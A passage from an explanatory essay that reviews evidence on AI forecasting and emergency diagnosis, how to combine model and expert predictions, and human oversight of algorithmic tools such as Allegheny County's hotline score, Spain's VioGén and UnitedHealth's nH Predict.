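Without the market price, the organisers' own models did barely better than always answering 50 per cent. They improved greatly when given the price, but would have done even better by just repeating it. These models have fewer tools than the leading entries, so they are a poor guide to the best systems. Still, 442 of the 527 entries did significantly worse than the price, and none demonstrably beat it once Dominus corrected for the number of tests. Cassi AI and the superforecasters came closest.

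The superforecasters also saw the price, so the finding that the best systems match them still stands. But the match means something different when both started from a summary of what many other people believed, some of whom may have known things that no newspaper had printed. Good Judgment describes a *Financial Times* test on American interest rate decisions in which an AI system matched the market but did not beat it, and the system's explanations referred to market-based trackers. If every trader relied on such systems, the price would contain less independent information.

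Tournament questions are also usually about whether something will happen, while an official choosing a policy needs to know what difference the policy would make. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that in tests about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how the chance of a stock market crash would change if a certain party won an election. Researchers at the institute expected newer systems to have improved but still to trail the best superforecasters. Even a good conditional forecast might mislead, because a bad economy can cause both the election result and the crash.

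Competitions that last four months do not measure skill at forecasting ten years ahead. Leading forecasters, both human and AI, have also repeatedly underestimated progress in AI, perhaps because they usually start from how often similar things happened in the past.

### Emergency patients on paper

Medical records, like market prices, already contain other people's judgement. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024), in *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, compared OpenAI's o1 model with two experienced physicians on 79 real cases from a Boston emergency department. Each listed likely diagnoses at three points: on arrival, after a doctor had first seen the patient, and on admission. The patients had already been treated, so the physicians and the model all worked from the records. Two other physicians graded the lists without knowing who or what had written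 them, and usually couldn't tell when asked to guess.

| Right or very nearly right, of 79 | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| On arrival | 52 | 43 | 38 |
| After the first doctor | 55 | 48 | 40 |
| On admission | 63 | 60 | 54 |

NDTV's *AI Diagnoses Rare Diseases Better Than Doctors, Major Study Finds* reports that the version published in *Science* in 2026 used 76 cases. The results were similar. *OpenAI o1 model outperforms human doctors in ER diagnoses* (Shah, 2026) gives the model's figure on arrival as 67 per cent.

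Compared with the physicians, the model did best when the record contained the least information. This counts against the idea that it merely repeated the treating doctors' opinions, because they had written hardly any when the patients arrived. As the record grew, the model's lead over the better physician shrank from nine cases to three. The physicians may have made better use of the additional facts, or the remaining cases may have been too hard for anybody, but it is difficult to tell from 79 cases. More text may not always favour the model. Adam Rodman, one of the researchers, doubts that it would have done as well on the records of someone who had spent a month in hospital, according to KIOS's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than ER doctors* (2026).

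This comparison was fair by Meehl's rules because the model and the physicians had the same information, so it can't test the complaint about missing context. The physicians never met the patients and also lacked whatever they would have noticed at the bedside. Nurses and doctors who had met the patients wrote the record and decided what was worth including.

Diagnosis is also only part of a doctor's job. Brodeur and colleagues point out that emergency doctors mostly decide how urgent a case is, where the patient should go and what to do immediately. In a separate experiment on practice cases, they measured what share of the diagnoses a doctor must not miss appeared on each list. An earlier version of the model, o1-preview, included a median of 92 per cent, not significantly more than the doctors did. But on five written cases about treatment and other next steps, its median score was 86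 per cent, compared with 34 per cent for physicians using ordinary reference sources.

Newer systems can ask for facts instead of receiving them all at once. Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, works through a case step by step, choosing which tests to order. Revell's *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* (2026) reports that it was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases. International Business Times UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (2026) adds that the system's tests had lower estimated costs and that the comparison was made in a controlled simulation. This largely answers the complaint that models can't seek out missing facts. But simulated patients don't misunderstand questions, leave out embarrassing symptoms or fail to return for blood tests, as real patients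 sometimes do.

### A second reader in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, where most patients see a clinical officer with three years of training and a year's internship. Its AI Consult tool sends the officer's notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o model at several points in a visit. The tool then shows a green mark if the model found no problem, a yellow mark with advice, or a red warning. The officer has to acknowledge a red warning before going on, but still makes every decision.

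*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared officers with and without the tool over 39,849 visits. Independent physicians checked the notes for errors. Officers with the tool made 32 per cent fewer errors in taking the patient's history, 16 per cent fewer in diagnosis and 13 per cent fewer in treatment. The tool prevented one diagnostic error in about every 18 visits. Several of the researchers work for OpenAI.

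Patients' own reports differed much less between the groups. In follow-up calls, 3.8 per cent of patients in the AI group and 4.3 per cent of the others said they were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

A later randomised trial of the tool used patients' health as its main measure. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* reports that, among more than 9,600 patients, the tool improved clinical decisions but did not significantly change short-term outcomes. Treatment failed in 2.2 per cent of visits with the tool and 2.0 per cent without it, according to ReachMD.

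The trial was too small to rule out a modest benefit. If each group had 4,800 patients and the tool prevented one treatment failure in ten, there would be about 86 failures with the tool and 96 without it, and chance alone would often produce a larger difference. Epocrates estimates that detecting modest gains would require more than 100,000 patients. Most people who visit a primary care clinic recover whether or not the officer makes a mistake, so even a real improvement in care would prevent few failures.

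Michigan Public describes an officer who says that without the tool she would have missed a referral for a child who may now need surgery. Such a success could matter enormously to one family without noticeably changing the trial's average result.

The fall in errors may also partly reflect better notes. The physicians who counted errors in the 2025 study saw only the notes. If an officer asked about a fever but didn't write it down, the physicians would have seen a missing question, and a tool that prompted her to record it would appear to have improved her care. During the study, the share of visits in which the officer's first entries drew a red warning fell from 45 to 35 per cent. The officers may have become better clinicians, better at writing what the tool checks for, or both.

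It helps if the person judging a treatment has also examined the patient. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) arranged this at two Nigerian clinics. Health workers drafted a plan for each patient and could revise it after feedback from a language model. Physicians at the clinics saw and treated the same patients, then assessed the plans without knowing which ones the model had influenced. The researchers also used laboratory tests for common conditions, which don't depend on how well anyone writes.

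### When the text is familiar or incomplete

A model might score well on published cases because it has read them. Brodeur and colleagues checked this with 143 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. o1-preview listed the correct diagnosis in 79.8 per cent of the cases published before its training data ended and 73.5 per cent of those published afterwards. They found no evidence of a real difference, but judging by the percentages, the later group had only 34 cases, so they could have missed a moderate effect of memory. The emergency cases are better evidence on this point because they came from patients' records.

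Removing a fact is a harsher check. ForecastBench's own models lost most of their apparent skill on market questions when they were not given the price. A clinical model might depend just as heavily on one phrase in a note, such as a colleague's guess at the diagnosis, and a test on complete records would not reveal it. A hospital could test for this by deleting the phrase and running the model again. It could also check that adding an irrelevant detail leaves the answer unchanged and that altering an important one changes it. These checks take little effort and should be repeated for each new model, because a successor to GPT-4o or o1 may lack its weaknesses but have new ones.

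The model also needs to detect when an essential fact is missing. Penda's staff included examples in GPT-4o's instructions so that missing vital signs, such as temperature and pulse, would trigger a red warning. For patients' histories, the model raised so many warnings about missing details that acting on all of them would have changed how the clinics worked, so the staff made it more lenient. Korom and colleagues admit that the missing details were not unreasonable to want. The model could detect gaps in the notes, but people who knew the clinics had to decide which ones were worth interrupting a consultation for, just as one decides whether another test is worth its cost.

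Part of the older criticism therefore no longer applies. For public events a few months away, most of the relevant facts are in writing somewhere, and the best systems now forecast about as well as the best people. A hospital record contains less of what matters. On written cases, language models already match or beat experienced physicians, so there is little reason to assume that a doctor reading the same file will understand it better. Her remaining advantage is what she can learn by examining and talking to the patient. A language model could use much of that too if she wrote it down, but a busy doctor leaves a good deal out and may not know which observations mattered until the patient comes back.

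## Combining a model's prediction with an expert's

A doctor who examines a patient can learn things that are not among a model's inputs, and a model weighs its inputs more consistently than she does, so a hospital could benefit from using both. But combining a good prediction with a worse one can also produce a prediction whose accuracy falls between the two. On average, people who receive a model's advice do better than they would alone but worse than the model.

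### When two predictions beat the better one

Suppose a model and a nurse each predict how many days a patient will stay in hospital. Neither predicts too high or too low on average, but the model's typical error is 1 day and the nurse's is 1.5 days. The hospital could use a weighted average of the two predictions. Its accuracy depends on the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and close to 1 if they rise and fall together almost perfectly.

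Write *m* for the model's typical error, *e* for the expert's and *r* for the correlation. The arithmetic uses the error variance, which is the average squared error: 1 for the model and 2.25 for the nurse. If the expert's prediction has a weight of *w* and the model's has the rest, then

error variance of the average = (1 − *w*)²*m*² + *w*²*e*² + 2*w*(1 − *w*)*rme*

The weight that makes this as small as possible is

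*w* = (*m*² − *rme*) / (*m*² + *e*² − 2*rme*)

and with that weight

error variance = *m*²*e*²(1 − *r*²) / (*m*² + *e*² − 2*rme*)

If the correlation is 0.2, the best weight for the nurse's prediction is 26 per cent. The combined prediction then has an error variance of about 0.82, compared with 1 for the model alone, and the typical error falls from 1 day to about 0.9.

| Correlation of errors | Nurse's best weight | Variance with best weights | Variance with equal weights |
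|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| 0.2 | 26% | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| 0.4 | 20% | 0.92 | 1.11 |
| 2/3 | 0% | 1.00 | 1.31 |

The gain disappears when the correlation is two-thirds. In general, this happens when the correlation equals the better predictor's typical error divided by the worse one's. The nurse's prediction is then no more useful than the model's prediction with random noise added. This would happen if she had only the model's inputs and the model already made the best possible use of them.

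If the nurse is replaced by a second model that is as accurate as the first, and the two models' errors have a correlation of 0.8, their best average has an error variance of 0.90. The nurse whose errors have a correlation of 0.2 with the first model's improves the prediction more, although she is much less accurate than the second model. A weaker expert can help only by making different errors, which usually requires information the model lacks.

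### Leaving the combination to a formula

To average the two predictions properly, the hospital asks the nurse to write hers down before she sees the model's. Otherwise she would probably move towards the model's figure, and the correlation between their errors would rise. The hospital then compares a few hundred pairs of predictions with how long the patients stayed, works out the best weights and applies them to every new patient. A hospital with no such records might weight the two predictions equally, but in this example the equal-weight average beats the model alone only if the correlation between the errors is below 0.25.

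Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, say the gains from statistically combining independent human and AI judgements are well documented. But fixed weights are the same for every patient. If the nurse knows that one man can't go home because his flat has flooded, her prediction for him still gets a weight of only 26 per cent.

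Another design uses the expert's observations, instead of her prediction, as inputs to the model. For example, a nurse might record whether each patient can walk to the bathroom unaided. In Einhorn's study, pathologists' ratings of separate features predicted survival better than their overall opinion did. This design can't use observations that are too rare to become inputs, such as that a patient's flat has flooded.

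Collecting observations can also be expensive. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) note that American privacy rules require someone to review medical text by hand before developers can use it for training, which is one reason models that read X-rays often use no other information about the patient. They also suggest that experts might answer strategically once they know that a machine will combine their opinions with its prediction. For example, a nurse who wants to keep a patient in bed for another night might overstate how weak he is.

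### What happens when people receive advice

Most organisations show the expert the model's prediction and let her make the decision. An ideal expert would do at least as well this way as any formula, because she could follow the model in ordinary cases and ignore it when she had relevant information that it lacked, such as that a patient's flat had flooded.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together. In more than 95 per cent of the combined systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. The paper reports results in standard deviations so that different tasks can be compared. People with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23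 worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

*Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) cites an earlier review, from 2021, with a similar result. People assisted by an algorithm did better than either people or the algorithm alone in only 16 of the 53 articles reviewed.

The average combines two kinds of experiment with very different results. The combination did 0.46 standard deviations better than the people alone when the people were better than the AI, but 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments by Cabrera and colleagues, who used the same interface and an equally accurate AI for different tasks.

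| Share correct | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying images of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |

If people's errors were unrelated to the AI's, at least one of the two would be right on 95 per cent of the birds and 88 per cent of the reviews. The bird-watchers achieved most of the possible gain, so they must have been good at telling when to trust the AI. The people reading reviews did little better than chance on their own, so they were usually wrong when they overrode the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust their own judgement.

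This is discouraging for the people who most need help. It also suggests that, as models improve, people advised by a model will do worse than the model alone in more and more jobs, unless they use the advice differently. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer, two of the most-studied remedies, made no significant difference.

The comparison is a little harsh, because whichever of the two does better in an experiment does so partly by luck. The experiments also included crowdworkers and students, not just doctors, but the evidence from professionals is not much more encouraging.

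### Advice that changes little

Advice can fail because people take little notice of it. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial by Imai and colleagues of the Public Safety Assessment, a risk score for people awaiting trial. Giving judges the score had little overall effect on their decisions or on how defendants later behaved. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi similarly found in a wider review that risk scores had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. Because the judges in the trial mostly decided as they would have anyway, the trial provides little evidence about what would have happened if they had followed the score.

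Judges sometimes use such scores. When Virginia introduced one for sentencing, judges gave longer sentences to people with higher scores and shorter sentences to people with lower scores. But they were lenient with young defendants despite their high scores, and they used the score less over time. The gains in public safety that its designers expected did not appear. The leniency may have been deliberate, since a judge can accept the prediction and still think that a young person deserves a shorter sentence.

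Lee and colleagues ran an experiment at a highly selective American university, which received 19,545 applications in the 2022 round they studied. Admissions officers saw a score from 1 to 10 beside each application, based on how likely someone with that record was to be admitted in earlier years. The researchers had trained two models on slightly different years of data. The models were about equally accurate but gave different scores to 73 per cent of applicants. For each application, a random draw determined which model's score the officers saw.

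When the models disagreed, showing officers the higher score raised the admission rate by 0.42 percentage points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Lee and colleagues conclude that the score officers saw had little effect on their decisions. That is probably right for most applicants. But only about 4 per cent of applicants in this group were admitted, and the data are compatible with an increase of up to about 1 percentage point, which would matter to an applicant near the borderline. In nearly half of the disagreements, the scores differed by a single step on the scale, which even an officer who trusted the score might overlook.

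The result is reassuring for applicants who happened to get the less favourable model, but a score that officers disregard also can't improve their decisions much. The experiment doesn't establish whether the scores improved decisions, because every application came with one and nobody could say which admissions were correct.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Radiologists in a study by Agarwal and colleagues did respond to an AI's advice, but they used it badly. The study recruited 227 radiologists to read chest X-rays from 324 past patients at Stanford. They saw the X-ray alone, with the AI's estimated probability of each condition, with the patient's clinical history (the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results), or with both. The AI was trained on about 250,000 X-rays and had no access to the history.

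Agarwal and colleagues measured accuracy against the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists, who each assessed every patient. By this standard, the AI was more accurate than 78 per cent of the radiologists in the experiment. Giving the radiologists the AI's predictions did not improve their diagnoses on average, but giving them the patient's clinical history did. The specialists had also seen the history, so part of its apparent benefit may be that people who read the same notes tend to agree. However, the researchers got the same results when they defined the correct diagnosis in several other ways.

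The radiologists moved their estimates towards the AI's predictions. Their diagnoses improved when those predictions were very confident and got worse when they were uncertain. The AI also made diagnoses more accurate when radiologists were unsure of their own reading and less accurate when they were confident in it.

An ideal decision-maker can't lose by receiving extra information, so the radiologists must have been combining it wrongly. Agarwal and colleagues describe how they did so with an equation that adds up the evidence:

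log odds of illness = *b* × (log strength of the AI's evidence) + *d* × (log odds from the radiologist's own reading)

For an ideal radiologist, *b* and *d* are both 1, and the AI's evidence includes only what she had not already learned from her own reading. The researchers found that actual radiologists gave the AI's evidence too little weight compared with their own, so *b* was smaller than *d*. The radiologists also treated the AI's evidence as independent of theirs, although both came largely from the same X-ray.

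Suppose half of the patients with a certain complaint have pneumonia. A radiologist sees a shadow on the X-ray and puts the probability at 80 per cent, or odds of 4 to 1. The AI's estimate is also 80 per cent. If it is based on the same shadow, she has learned nothing new and should stay at 80 per cent. If it is based on separate evidence of equal strength, the odds should rise to 16 to 1.

| Probability of pneumonia | AI saw the same shadow | AI found separate evidence |
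|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 80% | 94% |
| Radiologist who treats the evidence as separate | 94% | 94% |
| The same, but giving the AI half weight (*b* = 0.5) | 89% | 89% |

The radiologist in the last row makes both mistakes, so she is too confident if the evidence overlaps and not confident enough if it doesn't. The harm comes from counting shared evidence twice. Agarwal and colleagues show that giving the AI too little weight would not be harmful by itself, because a radiologist who moves only part of the way towards new evidence still gains something from it.

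She probably couldn't avoid this mistake without help, because the AI gives only a probability and she can't tell what that probability was based on. Participants made the mistake even though the researchers had told them that the AI used only the X-ray and had shown them 50 examples of its output.

### Overriding the wrong cases

The radiologists' low opinion of the AI's evidence is odd, because only 16 per cent of them said they thought the AI was inaccurate. They may have overrated their own accuracy. An expert who thinks she is right 90 per cent of the time will override a model that is right 80 per cent of the time whenever they disagree. If there are only two possible answers and she is actually right 70 per cent of the time, most of those overrides will be mistakes.

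In *Prognostic predictions in psychosis*, van Dee, Kia and colleagues (2025) found that a model's advice changed many of psychiatrists' predictions without improving them. They gave 24 psychiatrists, half of them still in training, written information about patients with a first episode of psychosis. The psychiatrists predicted whether each patient's symptoms would be in remission ten weeks later, and whether the patient would be functioning well socially. They then saw a model's prediction from the same information, along with how certain the model was, and could revise their own.

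| Share of predictions correct | Psychiatrists before advice | After advice | Model | Average of psychiatrist and model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remission of symptoms | 52% | 51% | 50% | 54% |
| Good social functioning | 72% | 72% | 79% | 79% |

The psychiatrists changed about a quarter of their predictions, and roughly as many moved in the wrong direction as in the right one. A simple average of their original predictions and the model's would have done better than letting them combine the two themselves.

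However, the model was too weak to be much of a test. Its predictions of symptoms were barely better than chance. Few patients recovered good social functioning, so a rule that always predicted failure would have been right more than 80 per cent of the time, which is better than every result in the second row. With only 66 patients, the advantage of averaging is also uncertain.

In some settings, people can override a model in the right cases. Lee and colleagues cite a study by De-Arteaga and colleagues in which child welfare hotline staff were less likely to follow a risk score when it was an incorrect estimate of the risk, even though some overrides required a supervisor's approval. But in an experiment by Sele and Chugunova, people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to step in when its recommendations were least accurate.

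Lack of practice may explain some of the failures. Berger and colleagues reviewed the 74 papers in Vaccaro's meta-analysis and found that a typical experiment consisted of one session of 30 cases, with no practice and no information about which answers had been right. People in such an experiment can't find out how accurate they or the AI are. Only 10 of the papers included conditions in which people received feedback.

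Conditions with feedback tended to have better results, especially when the AI also explained its answers. People who got explanations and feedback did about 0.30 standard deviations better than the better of the person or the AI alone, whereas people who got explanations without feedback did 0.31 worse. The first estimate comes from 24 results, and the true effect could plausibly be zero. No experiment had varied only the feedback, so the tasks with feedback may just have been ones where people could more easily add something. But the finding fits what Kahneman and Klein said about intuition, and employers could try giving feedback at little expense in jobs where outcomes arrive quickly.

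A more accurate AI could also make people less careful. *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* presents a formal model of recruitment in which people have less reason to pay attention as an AI improves. They may then miss its remaining errors, so a better AI can lead to worse decisions overall.

### Dividing the cases between them

If people combine evidence badly, an organisation can instead have a computer assign each case to either the model or an expert, which is called learned deferral. The developers collect past cases with predictions from both the model and the experts, and train a second model to estimate how often each is wrong about cases of a given kind. New cases then go to whichever is likely to do better. By contrast, a model that abstains whenever its confidence is low may pass on cases that are just as difficult for the expert.

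Agarwal and colleagues worked out such a policy for their X-rays. For each range of AI predictions, they compared the AI alone, a radiologist alone and a radiologist who could see the AI's prediction, and chose the option with the lowest total of

(cost of a missed diagnosis × expected harm from errors) + cost of the radiologist's time

The expected harm is measured in missed diagnoses. For example, if a missed diagnosis costs $1,000 and a radiologist's reading costs $10, a radiologist is worth using only where she prevents the equivalent of more than one missed diagnosis for every 100 cases she reads.

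With ideal radiologists, the best policy would leave the clearest cases to the AI and send the others to a radiologist who could see its prediction. With the actual radiologists, the best policy sent most cases either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who could not see its prediction. Seeing the prediction did not save the radiologists time. If they had combined the evidence correctly, many more cases would have gone to radiologists who could see the prediction, so training could change the best policy.

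Using only the AI's prediction to decide who reads an X-ray can lead to wrong diagnoses for patients with unusual histories. If the AI classifies an X-ray as clear, a radiologist may never see it, even if the doctor's notes contain something that would have changed the diagnosis. An organisation can send experts a random sample of the cases the AI handles alone to see how often this happens, but the sample will include few of the rarest exceptions.

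A simpler version of deferral decides once for each expert, instead of for each case, whether to use the model's prediction. In *Statistical Tests for Replacing Human Decision Makers with Algorithms*, Feng, Hong and colleagues (2024) studied doctors in China who judged whether couples planning a pregnancy were likely to have an abnormal birth. Their model was only moderately accurate, with an AUROC of about 0.68, but they were confident that it outperformed 46 per cent of the doctors. On records they had set aside, they replaced only those doctors' judgements with the model's. The share of abnormal births identified rose by 46.6 per cent, and the share of false alarms among normal births fell by 10.1 per cent. A more complex method that chose between doctor and model for each case did no better.

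Using the same approach, a court could have most judges follow the score's recommendation and let only the tenth or so who improve on it use their own discretion. But this requires a reliable measure of each person's performance, and the typical doctor in this study had only about 400 recorded diagnoses.

Feng and colleagues also warn that a model can appear better than a group of experts when it has no more information than they do. Suppose one doctor is relaxed and catches 50 per cent of ill patients, with false alarms for 10 per cent of healthy ones. Another doctor is anxious and catches 90 per cent, with false alarms for 50 per cent. On average, they catch 70 per cent with a false alarm rate of 30 per cent. A model with the same information, set to a false alarm rate of 30 per cent, might catch 80 per cent. The doctors' average is worse because they use different thresholds, and they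 could close the gap by agreeing on one.

### Recommendations only where they are needed

An organisation may want or need a person to decide every case. It can still choose when to show her the model's recommendation. McLaughlin and Spiess analyse this choice by asking what each recommendation changes. It has no effect if the manager ignores it or would have made the same decision anyway. Therefore,

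value of a set of recommendations = value of the manager's own decisions + the gain or loss from every decision that a recommendation reverses

Most developers train a model to recommend the best action given its inputs, as if the manager would always follow its recommendation. By this formula, they should look for cases in which the manager is likely to be wrong, the model is likely to be right, and the manager is willing to follow its recommendation.

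Suppose a manager considers 1,000 job applicants. In 600 clear cases she is right 95 per cent of the time and the model 80 per cent. In the other 400 she is right 55 per cent of the time and the model 75 per cent. If she sees the model's recommendation, she follows it half the time, more or less at random, and otherwise keeps to her own opinion.

| | Clear cases correct (of 600) | Other cases correct (of 400) | Total |
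|---|---|---|---|
| Manager alone | 570 | 220 | 790 |
| Model alone | 480 | 300 | 780 |
| Recommendations for everyone | 525 | 260 | 785 |
| Recommendations only for the other cases | 570 | 260 | 830 |

Showing the manager every recommendation does not improve the total, because her losses in the clear cases cancel her gains in the difficult ones. Withholding 600 recommendations raises the total by 45, even though neither she nor the model becomes more accurate. If she also followed every recommendation she saw, the total would be 870.

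*An Online Experiment on Compliance to Recommendation Algorithms in a Hiring Task* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2023) tested the idea in an online hiring game in which each participant made 25 decisions. Only the participants knew which job each person was applying for (engineering, sales or communications), and only the algorithm had access to the applicant's personality type. The researchers randomly varied how the algorithm chose its recommendations.

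Participants did better with recommendations designed to complement their own knowledge than with recommendations designed to be optimal given only the algorithm's information. The most successful algorithm was designed on the assumption that people would follow it only when they were uncertain. People using it did better than unassisted people and better than any algorithm could alone, a result that most of the experiments in the meta-analysis did not have.

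The task was artificial, though, and the researchers knew every applicant's true quality. A real employer doesn't learn how the people it rejected would have performed, so it can't easily tell where its managers go wrong. Managers may also behave differently once they understand the system. If a manager knows that the algorithm makes no recommendation when it predicts she will be right, the lack of one will make her more confident, even when that prediction is wrong. McLaughlin and Spiess allow for this in their model by letting her response depend on the whole pattern of recommendations. This makes the model more realistic, but it also means that results from one algorithm may not carry over to another.

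Both deferral and selective recommendations depend on recognising beforehand where the expert is likely to fail. Van Dee and colleagues tried to do this for the psychiatrists. On patients whose outcomes no more than three of eight psychiatrists had predicted correctly, the model did somewhat better than the psychiatrists. This is a weak result, since even a coin toss would beat the psychiatrists on cases chosen because most psychiatrists got them wrong. More importantly, the researchers found no difference between these patients and the others that would have shown in advance when to present the model's prediction.

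An employer that can't identify the difficult cases from past records could run an experiment instead. It could show recommendations for a random half of each kind of applicant, compare the results, and keep the recommendations only for the kinds where hiring improved.

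## Human oversight in organisations and in law

Many organisations have a person check a model's recommendations, and legislators increasingly require it. Even someone who can tell when the model is wrong needs an employer that lets her act on that judgement, and how much she can correct depends largely on her working conditions.

Suppose a welfare office uses a model to flag claims as fraudulent, and a clerk must confirm each flag before the office stops the payments. She needs information the model lacks, such as a letter from the claimant, because otherwise she is only repeating its work, probably less consistently. She needs time to read the letter, and with 300 flags to confirm in an eight-hour day, she has just over a minute and a half for each. She also needs the authority to reject a flag. If nobody tells her later which claims she let through were fraudulent, she can't learn whether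 her rejections were right. And if she could lose a bonus or her job for disagreeing with the model, she will probably stop doing it.

### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

A technical fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, showed what human reviewers can do under fairly good conditions. Workers on the county's child abuse and neglect hotline decide which reports to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a screening tool that uses public records to estimate how likely the children in a report are to be removed from their home or reported again. The tool gives each report a score from 1 to 20. If the score for removal is 18 or more, workers need a supervisor's approval to decide against an investigation.

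The county later found that the software had been reading some inputs as zero, including parts of families' history with child welfare services. Most scores were still right or nearly right, but some were badly wrong. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) compared the scores workers saw with the scores the tool should have shown.

Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, call workers chose to investigate almost 60 per cent of those that should have scored higher, and about 30 per cent of the rest. After visiting the families, social workers accepted more than half of the underrated cases for services, compared with 15 per cent of the others. The call workers had apparently identified families who needed services without knowing that the scores were faulty.

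They took some account of the tool. The share of all reports they investigated stayed at about 45 per cent after it was introduced, but among reports whose correct removal score was at least 18, the share rose from 58 to 71 per cent. They were less good at correcting scores that were too high. When the software wrongly flagged a report as requiring investigation, they still investigated 57 per cent of the time, compared with 66 per cent for all reports flagged this way.

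The study shows that workers can make up for faulty data, which is easier than improving on a model that is working properly. The workers could look up the correct family history in the county's records, and they knew what the caller had said. Another weakness is that the researchers recalculated the scores afterwards, when some of the information had changed, such as who was suspected of harming the child. An investigation that led to such a change could itself have raised the new score. De-Arteaga and colleagues think these changes had little effect on the scores.

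The call workers had information, time to examine it and the authority to disagree with the tool's score, although they sometimes needed a supervisor's approval. They had also made these decisions for years without a score. The tool gave them a number with no explanation, which may have helped, because they might not have checked the original records if they had been given a neat summary of the family's history.

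Overrides can also affect fairness. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) cites a finding that decisions based on the Allegheny tool alone would have been racially biased, and that workers reduced the bias by overriding the tool. But in *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, access to a risk score narrowed the racial gap in investigations of low-risk children. These results are compatible, because staff and a model can each reduce the other's bias if they are biased in different ways.

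### Police and the VioGén risk level

Spanish police use the VioGén system to estimate the risk that a man will attack his partner or former partner again. When a woman reports him, she answers a questionnaire that asks, for example, whether he used a weapon or showed controlling behaviour. A formula turns the answers into a risk level. According to The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025), women at higher levels may get regular patrols, a place in a shelter and police monitoring of the man's movements, while those at lower levels get less help.

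Officers can raise the computed level if they think the danger is greater. Police accept the computed level about 95 per cent of the time, according to officials cited in The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024). AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* attributes the same figure to a 2014 study, so the number may be out of date.

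The 95 per cent figure shows that officers rarely intervene, and critics treat it as proof that the algorithm is really deciding. It does not show whether officers intervene in the right cases. If the formula sets the level too low for 80 women in every 1,000 and officers raise it for 50, all 50 could be among those 80, or none could. To find out, the police would have to compare what later happened to the women whose level an officer changed with what happened to similar women whose level stayed the same.

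The published outcomes are worrying but hard to interpret. According to the interior ministry, about 8 per cent of women rated at negligible risk and 14 per cent of those rated at low risk later reported further harm. Since 2007, current or former partners have killed at least 247 women after a VioGén assessment. The New York Times found that in a judicial review of 98 of these killings, VioGén had rated 55 of the women at negligible or low risk.

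That is 56 per cent of the deaths, but judging the formula also requires knowing what share of all the women assessed had such ratings. If the share were 80 per cent, their average risk would have been about a third of that of women rated higher, and the formula would have ranked the women usefully. It could still have given many of those with low ratings too little protection. The ratings also affect the outcomes, because patrols presumably prevent some attacks on women at the higher levels.

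An officer who has sat with a frightened woman may well know something that the questionnaire misses. But raising her risk level commits the police to more patrols and monitoring, so an officer at a short-staffed station has a reason not to raise it. The women can't easily correct a mistake themselves. Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén* found that only 35 per cent of women knew their score. Eticas, which audits algorithms, had offered the ministry a free confidential audit without result, so it reverse-engineered the system from outside.

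The government overhauled VioGén in January 2025 and abolished the negligible risk level. This helps women whose risk the formula underestimates, even if no officer notices the error, but it does not make officers better at recognising women who need much more protection than their score indicates.

### The dispute over nH Predict

In the United States, private insurers run Medicare Advantage plans, an alternative to the government's health insurance for older people. UnitedHealth, the largest insurer, owns naviHealth, which reviews claims for care after a hospital stay. naviHealth's nH Predict tool compares a patient with earlier ones and estimates, among other things, how long the patient will stay in a nursing facility.

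In November 2023 two families sued UnitedHealth, alleging that it used AI to deny care to elderly patients. One was the family of Gene Lokken, who broke his leg and ankle at 91. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* reports that UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and that his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. WSFL's *UnitedHealth sued for allegedly using AI to deny elderly patients care* reports the plaintiffs' claim that the company limited its employees' freedom to depart from the AI tool and threatened them with discipline or dismissal.

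UnitedHealth Group gives a very different account in its *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026). It says that about 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, use nH Predict to plan patients' discharge and to help decide when to review a case. Coordinators can approve care, but only the company's medical directors, about 122 physicians, can refuse it. The company says they do so without relying on the tool.

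| | Plaintiffs allege | UnitedHealth says | Court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who refuses care | nH Predict, in place of doctors | Physicians, case by case | Undecided |
| Pressure on staff | Targets, discipline and dismissal | Denies it | Ordered documents on pay, evaluation and discipline |
| Errors | Patients win 90% of appeals | Denies it | Undecided |

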